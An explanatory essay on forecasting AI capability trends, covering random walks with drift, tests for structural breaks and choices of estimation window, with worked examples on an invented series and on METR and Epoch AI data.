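Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift to forecast the costs of technologies on a log scale. They found that it was more accurate on average than a regression line, especially at short lead times. It also needs very little arithmetic. The estimated drift is the average change, which for the invented series is

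(6.9 − 0.7) ÷ 11 = 0.564 doublings a quarter.

This estimate depends only on the first and last values, because the quarterly changes add up to the difference between them. The forecast for quarter 16 is the last value plus four quarters of drift, or 6.9 + 4 × 0.564 = 9.15.

The variance of the forecast error is

K² × (h + h²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of the changes (0.398), h is the lead time in quarters (4) and m is the number of changes (11). The first term comes from future shocks. Each has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so h shocks have a variance of hK². The second term comes from the estimated drift. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies any error in the drift by h, which multiplies the variance by h².

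For quarter 16, the bracket equals 4 + 16/11 = 5.45. The standard error is 0.398 × √5.45 = 0.93, and the multiplier is again 1.812. The interval therefore extends 1.69 doublings to either side of the forecast. It runs from 7.47 to 10.84, or from 3 to 31 hours, and contains both 8.8 and 10.4.

The two methods differ most in how they treat scatter. The least-squares formula includes only the scatter of the target point, which adds 1 to the sum under the square root at every lead time. In a random walk, the shocks accumulate between now and the target date, so they add h instead. The table shows the half-width of each 90% interval for the invented series, in doublings.

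| Lead time | Least squares | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2 quarters | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.69 |
| 2 years | 1.24 | 2.68 |
| 3 years | 1.45 | 3.62 |

One quarter ahead, the random walk interval is narrower than the single-trend interval. The bend in the trend affects quarter-to-quarter changes less than it affects distances from a single line, so K is smaller than s. Two quarters ahead, the random walk interval is wider, and three years ahead it is two and a half times as wide on the log scale.

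The random walk is nevertheless the wrong model for this series, because all the scatter in the invented data is temporary and the only lasting change is the steeper slope. Its central forecast of 9.15 is even slightly lower than the regression line's, because its drift is an average of the old and new pace. The interval contains the faster path only because it allows for a run of favourable permanent shocks, which would have much the same effect as a change of slope.

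That room makes the interval too wide to be of much use for planning at long lead times. Three years ahead, it would still contain the trend at the recent pace, but it would extend from about 18 hours to 2,650 hours.

Measurement noise causes another problem, because a random walk treats every error in the last value as permanent. In the invented series, the last value is 6.9, which is 0.3 below the underlying trend. If it had been 7.2, the random walk forecast for quarter 16 would have been 0.41 higher, and the regression forecast 0.13 higher. METR's estimate for a single model can easily be wrong by a doubling, so starting a forecast from the newest point alone may be unwise.

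The next table compares how the three methods treat the five sources of error.

| Source of error | Least squares | METR's bootstrap | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | Included if it shows up as scatter | Only from the choice of tasks and variation between runs | Included if it shows up as scatter, but treated as permanent |
| Scatter of models | Included | Left out | Included, but treated as permanent |
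| Uncertainty in the slope | Included if the scatter is independent | Only from tasks and runs | Included if the average pace is constant |
| Wrong choice of curve | Left out, although a poor fit raises s | Left out | Left out, although past changes of pace raise K |
| A later break | Left out | Left out | Left out, although permanent shocks leave some room for one |

### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

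A single AI series is too short to show whether a formula's intervals have the right coverage. Farmer and Lafond got around the same problem in their field by combining many short series. They collected 66 cost or price histories, for products ranging from transistors and solar modules to polyester fibre and milk, and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement.

They then ran hindcasts, or backtests. For each technology and each possible past year, they estimated the drift and K from the preceding five yearly changes, then forecast the cost in every later year for up to 20 years. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Because some technologies fluctuate far more than others, they divided each error by the estimated K before combining the errors.

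The random walk formula predicts how fast these scaled errors should grow. With only five changes, K is itself very uncertain, which doubles the expected squared error. The prediction is therefore

expected squared error = 2 × (h + h²/5).

That is 2.4 after one year, 20 after five years and 200 after twenty, so the typical error should grow from about 1.5 times K after one year to 14 times K after twenty. Up to five years ahead, future shocks contribute at least as much to the error as the uncertain drift does. Beyond that, the drift contributes more.

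The actual errors grew with the lead time in roughly this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to autocorrelated shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. Neighbouring shocks then reinforce each other instead of partly cancelling out. Some of this autocorrelation may come from the data, since averaging costs over each year can create it.

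To correct for it, they let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

change = drift + new shock + θ × previous shock.

When θ is 0, this is the ordinary random walk. With a θ of 0.63, the predicted squared errors are almost twice as large at long lead times. They matched the hindcast errors well over nearly the whole 20 years. The shape of the error distribution also agreed with the t-distribution the formula implies.

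Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen the value in advance. It is still some evidence, because one value had to fit 20 lead times at once, and possibly none would have. Estimating θ directly from the separate series gave an average of only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low to explain the errors. The higher value may therefore also compensate for other problems, including changes of pace. They say the series are too short to tell whether the model is correctly specified.

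They applied the corrected formula to solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years. Their central forecast continued that decline to 2030. But they also gave a probability of about 5% that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013, because permanent shocks can outweigh many years of steady improvement.

For the invented series, a θ of 0.63 would widen the one-year interval to between 7.0 and 11.3, or from about 2 to 43 hours. This value may well not apply to AI capability, because measurement noise pushes the correlation between successive changes in the opposite direction. A result that is too high by chance makes one change too large and the next too small. In the invented series the correlation is −0.16, but eleven changes are too few to estimate it reliably. Farmer and Lafond used one value for all technologies for the same reason.

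The hindcasts are good evidence that single trends can work without a test for breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not test for breaks or remove them, although some of the series clearly changed pace. The 6,391 errors include those that followed these changes, and the corrected formula matched the errors as a whole. They conclude that breaks were too small or too rare to make forecasting impossible.

Their results also support using long histories. When they estimated the drift from 16 yearly changes instead of 4, the errors shrank by about as much as expected if each technology's average pace were constant. If large changes of pace had been common, old data would have made the forecasts worse. This is evidence against fitting only the most recent stretch of a series by default, although an AI trend that has visibly sped up may be a different case.

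However, the evidence is an average over many technologies. The formula could be right overall and still give intervals that are much too narrow for technologies that have just changed pace, if its intervals for steady ones are too wide. A forecaster who chose a series because it recently changed pace would then get an interval that is much too narrow.

The selection of technologies also made the task easier. Farmer and Lafond judged whether a technology had improved from its full history, including years after many of the forecasts. On that basis they removed 13 technologies, among them nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out.

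AI capability has also improved faster than these technologies. The time horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53, halved about every ten months. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, so a forecaster should not assume that fast progress is steady. At lead times beyond eleven years, the technologies tended to improve slightly less than predicted, whereas the worry with recent AI trends is that a single trend line predicts too little improvement.

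Using another variable instead of time may not solve the problem. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared these forecasts with ones based on Wright's law, which relates a product's cost to the total amount produced so far. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. When one method predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Agreement between two trend forecasts is therefore weak evidence that either is right, because the same change of pace can make both wrong.

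## Testing whether the trend has broken

The invented series strays from its single fitted line for several quarters at a time, which could be due to a change in the trend or to chance. Tests for a structural break measure how much better two lines fit than one and compare that improvement with what random scatter alone would produce.

### A break at a known date

In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break whose date the analyst knows in advance. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the points before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test weighs the improvement against the scatter that remains:

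F = ((R₁ − R₂) ÷ 2) ÷ (R₂ ÷ (n − 4)).

R₁ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, R₂ is the sum around the two separate lines, and n is the number of points. The test divides the improvement in fit, R₁ − R₂, by 2 because the second line adds two parameters, a height and a slope. It divides the remaining scatter, R₂, by n − 4 because the two lines have four parameters in total.

Suppose the forecaster of the invented series knows that developers adopted a new training method after quarter 6. A single line leaves a sum of squared residuals of 1.99. Separate lines for the two periods leave 0.28 each, or 0.56 in total, so F = (1.43 ÷ 2) ÷ (0.56 ÷ 8) = 10.2. If the trend had stayed the same and the points scattered independently, F (with 2 and 8 degrees of freedom) would exceed 4.46 only 5% of the time and 10.2 about 0.6% of the time, so this is strong evidence of a break.

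The test needs some data from after the break to detect it. With values up to quarter 8, F is 3.7, below the 5% threshold of 6.9 for such a short series. F first passes the threshold in quarter 9, when F is 6.1 and the threshold is 5.8. The forecaster would have used the old trend for three quarters before the test result justified dropping it.

The forecaster also has to choose the break date using information from outside the series. If they pick quarter 6 because the chart seems to bend there, 4.46 is too low a threshold.

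### Searching for the date

In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how to test for a break at an unknown date. The analyst calculates F for every possible date, usually leaving out the first and last 15% of the series, and keeps the highest value. This requires a higher threshold than testing one known date, because the highest of many values is more likely to be large by chance. Similarly, one die shows a six in 17% of throws, but at least one of seven dice shows a six in 72%. Unlike dice throws, F values for neighbouring dates are related because they share most of their data, but searching still tends to produce a higher value than testing a single date. In a long series, the 5% threshold for a change in two quantities is 3.00 for a known date and about 5.86 for a searched one.

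For the invented series, we can try every date that leaves at least three points on each side.

| Break after quarter | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10.9 | 15.1 | 15.0 | 10.2 | 17.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The highest F, 17.1, is far above 5.86. However, Andrews's tables assume a long series and do not strictly apply to a regression on time. With twelve points, it is safer to divide the 5% by the seven dates and test each F at the 0.7% level. This raises the threshold to 9.8, which the invented series still exceeds. That threshold is stricter than necessary because the seven F values are related. A forecaster can find a more exact one by simulating thousands of straight-line series of twelve points and recording the highest F in each.

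However, the search puts the break after quarter 7 instead of quarter 6, because the value in quarter 7 happens to be 0.3 below the underlying trend and the next one 0.2 above it. The fitted lines have slopes of 0.41 and 0.71, with a jump of about one doubling between them, although the underlying trend has no jump. Breaks after quarters 4 and 5 fit almost as well. A forecaster can therefore be confident that the trend changed but unsure when, and the estimate of the new slope depends on the break date.

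In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method finds the best dates for one break, then for two, then for more, and tests whether each extra break improves the fit enough to justify adding it. It requires a minimum number of points between breaks. With a minimum of three, the invented series has room for three breaks, but each of the four lines would then be fitted to only three points and could follow the noise closely. A few dozen noisy points will rarely support more than one or two breaks.

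These tests also assume that the scatter is temporary. A random walk with constant drift often wanders away from a straight line for long stretches, and a test on its values will find far too many breaks. If shocks may be permanent, the forecaster should test the quarterly changes instead. In the invented series, the average change was 0.4 up to quarter 6 and 0.7 afterwards. The difference of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.23, so it is 1.3 standard errors from zero, below the 5% threshold of 2.3. The same twelve points therefore give strong evidence of a break if the scatter is temporary, but very little if the shocks are permanent.

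### The 2024 break in benchmark scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a simpler rule to the capability scores behind the ECI. It fits two connected lines to the best models' scores, estimates the date where the lines meet, and counts an acceleration as detected if the second slope is at least twice the first. The best-fitting date was April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95-fold, which fell just short of the paper's threshold.

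The 95% interval around the single slope of 0.55 units a year contains neither the slope before the break nor the one after it. Using the later slope of 0.689 would add 0.42 units over three years, which makes the forecast time horizon 4.7 times as long under the paper's conversion formula. The central forecast would rise from 17 weeks to about 80, well above the published upper limit of 30.

To test how soon the rule would detect an acceleration, the researchers generated artificial benchmark scores in which progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast. With moderate noise, the rule detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them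 did, and the size of the acceleration made little difference.

The rule was much less reliable when nothing had changed. In artificial data without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and length of the data. Suppose the pace doubles in 20 out of 100 periods and the rule detects every doubling. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only 40% of its alarms would be correct. The paper recommends using the rule to flag possible accelerations and then looking for other evidence. One reason for the false alarms is that the rule, unlike the F test, ignores the uncertainty in the two slopes it compares.

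Other evidence for the 2024 break comes from Epoch AI, which compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. Three of the curves were a single straight line, a line with one possible break, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long text before answering, and other models. The other five accelerated smoothly, and the fastest would reach infinity on a finite date.

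Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each one to the early part of a series, predicted the later points, then added one observation to the training data and repeated this. This kind of backtest is called expanding-window validation. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, but it may not predict later data any better.

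Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training methods may not improve scores on this benchmark, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. The series also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

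This comparison supports a break more strongly than it supports any particular curve. When Epoch AI dropped single observations or short stretches of data, the ranking of the curves could change, and several accelerating curves did well on each measure. Fitting a separate line for reasoning models also benefits from hindsight. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so a forecaster that summer had no data for the second line. A straight-line forecast starting in September 2024 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

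### Has the pace changed again?

Estimates for single years are too uncertain to show when the trend in METR's time horizon broke. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 104 days for models released in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, compared with about 210 historically. Both found that progress had sped up, but their figures for 2024 differ by a factor of 1.8.

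According to Faisal, the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, about half the original seven. Progress did not necessarily speed up again during 2026, because 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, lies within the interval around METR's January estimate. The tasks also changed between the January estimate and the November update.

The faster pace may not extend to all kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own results, because developers can train models most easily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

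The human-time scale may explain part of the 2024 break. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in that scale, and the best models crossed most of it between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. The scale cannot explain the fast pace since then in the same way, because the best models' horizons have stayed above 30 minutes.

The most recent evidence of a break comes from a single company, Anthropic. It gave METR access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main result, which is that progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable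 methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. Estimates from different methods span a wider range than the 95% interval, and a ratio of 1.1 would hardly be a break in the trend. METR also warned that models may be overfitted to the benchmarks, and that Anthropic's slow progress in earlier years may have inflated the ratio.

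The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the benchmark data alone cannot establish whether it has.

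nostalgebraist separates the ECI by company and argues that the breaks of 2024 and 2025 should not be combined into a fourfold acceleration, because each company sped up only once. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. OpenAI had the best models after the first break, so its trend was also the trend of the best models overall until Anthropic caught up and took the lead.

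The explanation for the second break also affects the forecast. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI did a year earlier, in which case the new pace might simply continue. METR instead estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with research might account for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, better models could speed up research further, and the trend might keep getting steeper.

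Trends can also slow down. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its doubling time lengthened from less than five months to about nine. A forecaster who extended the 2023 pace by two years would have predicted 36-fold growth instead of about sixfold.

### A jump, a steeper line or a curve

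A trend can break in several ways. In a jump, the level rises once and the old pace then resumes, as might happen if a company released a much larger model and then improved it at the usual rate. In a change of slope, each period after the change brings more progress than the periods before it. In a smooth acceleration, the pace keeps rising, so no single date marks the change.

The table shows how differently these shapes extend the invented series. The forecasts are central estimates of the best time horizon. A smaller sum of squared residuals means a closer fit to the twelve known values.

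| Shape | Squared residuals | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump after quarter 7, same slope | 1.04 | 6 hours | 25 hours |
| Single straight line | 1.99 | 10 hours | 57 hours |
| Jump and new slope after quarter 7 | 0.38 | 16 hours | 116 hours |
| New slope after quarter 6, no jump | 0.56 | 23 hours | 207 hours |
| Quadratic curve | 0.67 | 56 hours | 2,340 hours |

The series was built with a new slope and no jump, and a quadratic curve fits it almost as well as that shape does. Two years ahead, the curve's forecast is eleven times as long as the new slope's. The curve's pace rises from about 1 doubling a quarter at the end of the data to about 1.5 two years later, although the data contain no evidence about the pace at that point. The shape with both a jump and a new slope fits best, even though the series has no jump. It has more fitted parameters than the other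 shapes, so its close fit is weaker evidence for it.

Chow's test allows the level and the slope to change together, and a smooth curve will often trigger it as well, so a significant F does not show which shape to use. The forecaster can test the shapes separately. For a break after quarter 6, a change of slope alone gives F = 23.0 and a jump alone gives 0.1, against a 5% threshold of 5.1 for one extra parameter. But this result assumes that the forecaster knows the date of the break. If the break is placed one quarter later, a jump alone reduces the sum of squared residuals by almost half.

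Analysts disagree about the shape of Anthropic's recent progress for the same reason. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) writes that if only the public models are counted, a single step up at Mythos, a more capable family of models, could fit the data with no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, because they continue along a steeper line. Including them raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

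The trend may have both jumped and steepened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later gave a ratio of 1.69. dprkay cautions that the pattern may be noise that happens to match prior expectations. If part of the recent gain was a single jump, a forecast that treats all of it as a faster pace will be too high, and the error will grow with the lead time.

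### Could progress be levelling off?

Some analysts see the start of a plateau in METR's measurements, but those measurements do not distinguish between the four curves in Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the 15 record-setting models in METR's earlier data, up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

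This result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured the errors. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. A 10% error on a 150-minute horizon is 15 minutes, which adds 225 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting zero for a model with a 4-minute horizon adds only 16. The sigmoid therefore follows the latest few models closely and almost ignores the early ones, which contain most of the evidence for steady doubling. Its squared error was a twelfth of the error for METR's exponential curve, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two curves were fitted by different criteria.

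We can check this sigmoid against later measurements. A sigmoid reaches half of its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, the best model METR had measured by August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the curve was no higher than that at its inflection point in June, its ceiling was at most about 4.6 hours. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer with its January tasks, which would raise the ceiling to about 7 hours.

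METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, roughly two weeks after the paper, but the interval was too wide to rule out the simple sigmoid's ceiling of 7 hours. By November, METR put the horizons of the best models at about a work week. That is far above the ceiling, even allowing for the change of tasks, so the simple sigmoid failed within a year.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, one for the basic language model and one for its reasoning ability. Each part follows its own sigmoid, and their effects multiply. The researchers estimated that the basic part passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning part would reach its own in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it.

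The November results also count against this forecast. The two-part model predicts a value below the exponential trend by the end of 2026, and that trend stays under 20 hours in Cotra's January calculation, whereas a work week is about 40 hours. This test is less direct than repeated measurements on unchanged tasks, and the reported doubling time of 3.6 months does not by itself show the pace since July.

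The general argument behind the two-part model is harder to test. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of sigmoids can keep growing as long as new technologies replace those that have levelled off. If new technologies run out, growth stops. In their simplified proof, which assumes evenly spaced inflection points, the growth rate falls as each technology passes its inflection point, so the line on a log scale should gradually flatten. METR's line has become steeper. But a new technology with a larger effect than earlier ones could still steepen the line for a while, so the recent acceleration does not rule out a later plateau.

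## Choosing how much history to use

A forecaster who thinks a trend has changed pace still has to decide which points to fit. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time was 212 days for models released since 2019, but 165 days for those released since 2023. Forecasts that start from the same horizon and use these two figures differ by a factor of 1.4 after one year and 2.8 after three. In statistics, the window is the stretch of recent data used in a fit, and the bandwidth is the window's length.

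Points from before a break bias the fitted slope towards the old pace. Dropping them removes this bias, but the remaining points may be too few to estimate the new slope well.

### What a short window costs

Suppose the forecaster fits a line to the last m quarterly values, which scatter independently around a straight trend with a standard deviation of σ. As in the single-trend interval, the height of the line in the middle of the window has a variance of σ²/m, and the slope has a variance of σ²/S. For m consecutive quarters,

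S = m × (m² − 1) ÷ 12.

S grows roughly with the cube of the window's length, so halving the window makes the variance of the slope about eight times as large. The variance is σ²/143 with twelve points and σ²/17.5 with six.

The middle of the window lies (m − 1)/2 quarters before the last value. A forecast h quarters ahead therefore reaches h + (m − 1)/2 quarters from the middle, and the formula for the single-trend interval becomes

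forecast variance = σ² × (1 + 1/m + (h + (m − 1)/2)² ÷ S).

For a forecast one year ahead, the bracket equals 1.71 with twelve points, 2.46 with eight, 3.58 with six and 7.30 with four. The multiplier t also rises, from 1.81 with twelve points to 2.92 with four. For the same estimated scatter, an interval based on four points is therefore 3.3 times as wide as one based on twelve.

### What old points cost

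In the invented series, the underlying trend steepened after quarter 6. Extended backwards, the new trend line meets the old one at quarter 6 but is 0.4 below it in quarter 5 and 2.0 below it in quarter 1. Including the earlier points therefore raises the left end of the fitted line, which makes it less steep and lowers the forecast.

An eight-point window starts in quarter 5, and each extra doubling in that quarter lowers the forecast for quarter 16 by half a doubling, so the 0.4 causes a bias of −0.2. The next table repeats this calculation for other windows, assuming that the recent pace continues and that σ is 0.22. The last column combines the bias with the error from noise by adding their squares and taking the square root. It leaves out the scatter of the new value, which is the same for every window.

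| Points in window | Bias | Error from noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 8 | −0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.71 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 12 | −1.16 | 0.19 | 1.18 |

The eight-point window is slightly better than the six-point one, even though it includes two quarters from before the change. If σ were 0.5, its advantage would be larger, with a combined error of 0.64 against 0.80. But adding two more old points makes the bias much larger than the error from noise. A forecaster can't compute this table for a real series, because the bias depends on the true date and size of the break.

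### Cutting at the estimated break

The simplest option is to estimate when the trend broke and fit only the points after that. If the estimate is right, the forecast has no bias.

In the invented series, the search put the break one quarter too late. Fitting only the five points after that date gives a forecast of 9.9, or 16 hours, whereas using the correct date gives 10.4, or 22.5 hours. The usual interval formula treats the date as known, so it leaves out the error from misdating the break.

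More data would not necessarily solve the problem. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, explain that as a series gets longer, the break's estimated position as a fraction of the series converges to the true value, but the error in the date itself does not shrink to zero. When the break is small, the usual confidence intervals contain the true date too rarely. Another method has more accurate coverage, but its intervals can be as long as the whole series.

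Dropping older data works best after a large break, which is easier to date. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, tested this on artificial series of 100 observations in which one variable helped to predict another and its influence changed after observation 75. The table shows the squared forecast error as a percentage of the squared error from using all the data.

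| Method | Smaller break | Break twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at the true date | 75% | 37% |
| Cut at the estimated date | 86% | 40% |
| Average over many windows | 79% | 56% |

After the larger break, estimating the break date instead of knowing it reduced the improvement only slightly. After the smaller break, it removed almost half of the improvement, and averaging over windows worked better. When there was no break, cutting at an estimated date raised the squared error by about 2%, and averaging raised it by 3%.

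### Keeping some of the older data

Pesaran and Timmermann show that a forecaster can reduce squared error by keeping some data from before a break, even when the date of the break is known. The best share of old data to keep is larger when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, or when the new observations are noisier than the old ones. Nocciola, in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, finds that older data can also help when several series share a long-run relationship.

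AI capability series often meet the last two conditions. A forecaster who suspects that the pace changed recently may have data on only a few models released since then, and METR's estimates are noisiest for the newest models.

For a forecast based on a simple average, such as the average quarterly change, the best share has a short formula:

share of old observations = 1 ÷ (2 × n × λ²).

n is the number of observations after the break, and λ is the size of the break divided by the standard deviation of the noise, which is assumed to be constant. With six new observations and λ = 0.5, the share is one third, so the forecaster should add three old observations to the six new ones. With λ = 1, the share falls to one twelfth, or about half an observation, and the forecaster may as well drop the old data.

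The case for this option when the date is uncertain is that a window reaching back a little too far does less harm than one that is far too short. However, the formula also requires the size of the break, which is hard to estimate from a few points. In the simulations, estimating both the date and the size and then calculating the best share was usually slightly worse than cutting at the estimated date.

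Cross-validation chooses a starting point for the data without estimating the break. The forecaster tries several starting points, predicts the most recent observations from the earlier data in each window, and keeps the starting point with the smallest squared error. Pesaran and Timmermann held back the last quarter of the data to test the forecasts. They recommended windows with at least two or three times as many points as the model has parameters, or at least four to six points for a straight line.

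In the invented series, one-fourth of the data is three observations. With at least four points in each fit, the typical error in predicting quarters 10 to 12 was 0.28 doublings for lines that started in quarter 4, 0.26 for quarter 5 and 0.28 for quarter 6. Cross-validation therefore selects quarter 5, which gives an eight-point window for the final forecast. If we leave out the prediction for quarter 12, cross-validation selects quarter 6 instead. Three forecasts are too few to choose reliably between windows with such similar errors.

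### Letting old data fade

A forecaster can also keep all the data but give older points less weight. Exponential weights shrink by a constant factor for each period of age. With a quarterly factor of 0.8, a value from four quarters ago gets 0.41 times the weight of the newest one.

The best weights depend on how the series changes. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, found that exponential weights are close to optimal if the average drifts a little every period. A factor of 0.8 suits an average that typically moves by 0.22 times the noise each period. After a sudden break, the best weights are instead equal on each side of the break. Each earlier observation gets 1 ÷ (1 + kλ²) times the weight of a later one, where k is the number of observations before the break and λ is the size of the break relative to the noise. With six old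 observations and a break as large as the noise, each old one should count one seventh as much as a new one.

Smooth weights therefore suit a locally stationary series, but after a sudden break, dropping the earlier data can be much more accurate. Pesaran and colleagues considered 100 observations with a break, twice the size of the noise, ten observations before the end. They calculated that, compared with equal weights, exponential weights with a factor of 0.95 would lower the squared error by 20%, while using only the data after the true break date would lower it by 74%.

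The case for smooth weights is stronger when the date of the break is unknown. Pesaran and colleagues show that in long series an error in the date generally matters more than an error in the size of the break. They therefore averaged the best weights over all possible break dates, which gives observation t out of T a weight proportional to −ln(1 − t/T). For the last observation, where this expression is infinite, they use ln T instead.

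Of the eleven quarterly changes in the invented series, the newest two each get 21% of the weight, and the oldest gets less than 1%. This raises the average change from 0.56 doublings with equal weights to 0.67. In forecasts of economic growth in nine industrial countries, these weights improved on equal weights more than any other method did, while methods that relied on estimated break dates performed poorly.

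Exponential weights require a choice of factor, which takes the place of the choice of window length. In Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, the forecaster tries many factors and keeps the one with the smallest squared error in past one-step forecasts. This works without knowing whether the series drifts, breaks or stays the same, but it takes time to respond to a break. For a jump in the average and a window with equal weights, the waiting time is roughly

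(noise ÷ size of the jump) × √(3 × number of observations).

With 12 observations and a jump as large as the noise, the wait is 6 quarters. If the jump is half as large, the wait is 12 quarters, as long as the whole series. The formula is an approximation for long series, so these figures are rough.

Giraitis and colleagues forecast with a weighted average of past values, which always lags behind a rising series. To limit this lag on a steady trend, the method uses a very short window, which averages away little of the noise. For an AI trend, a weighted average of the quarterly changes or a weighted line makes more sense. In the invented series, a weighted line with a factor of 0.9 forecasts 9.5 for quarter 16, or 12 hours. Factors of 0.8 and 0.7 give 14 and 15 hours.

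A dozen points are also too few for the available software. The package described in *Adaptive forecasting* (Dalla, Giraitis and Kapetanios) requires at least 21 observations and, by default, evaluates each factor on its last 50 forecasts.

### Averaging over windows

A forecaster can average the forecasts from several windows instead of choosing one. Recent points then count more because they are in every window, while the oldest points are only in the longest. For the invented series, the average forecast over all windows from four to twelve points is 9.9, or 16 hours.

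In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick calculated the effect of averaging forecasts from different estimation windows for a random walk whose drift changes at most once in 100 periods. If the drift didn't change, averaging raised the squared error by about 1% of the noise variance compared with using all the data. If the drift changed by one standard deviation of the noise, averaging lowered the squared error by about a third of the noise variance. The number of windows and the length of the shortest one made much less difference. After large breaks, exponential weights with a factor of 0.95 did better than averaging, but a factor of 0.99 did worse.

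They also compared averaging with cutting at an estimated break. Averaging was better for breaks of up to 0.75 times the noise, and cutting was better when the break was as large as the noise. If the slope of an AI series rises by 0.4 doublings a quarter, the better choice depends on how correlated the measurement errors are. In the earlier example, the difference between two horizon estimates with independent errors had a standard error of 0.71 doublings. The break is then 0.57 times the noise, so averaging looks better. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error was 0.32, so the break is 1.3 times the noise, which favours cutting. This comparison is rough because successive changes share a measurement and so are not independent.

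In a test on weekly returns of 20 stock index futures, averaging over windows lowered the typical error by 3.2% compared with cutting the data at estimated breaks. Using all the data lowered it by 3.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from not cutting the data at those breaks.

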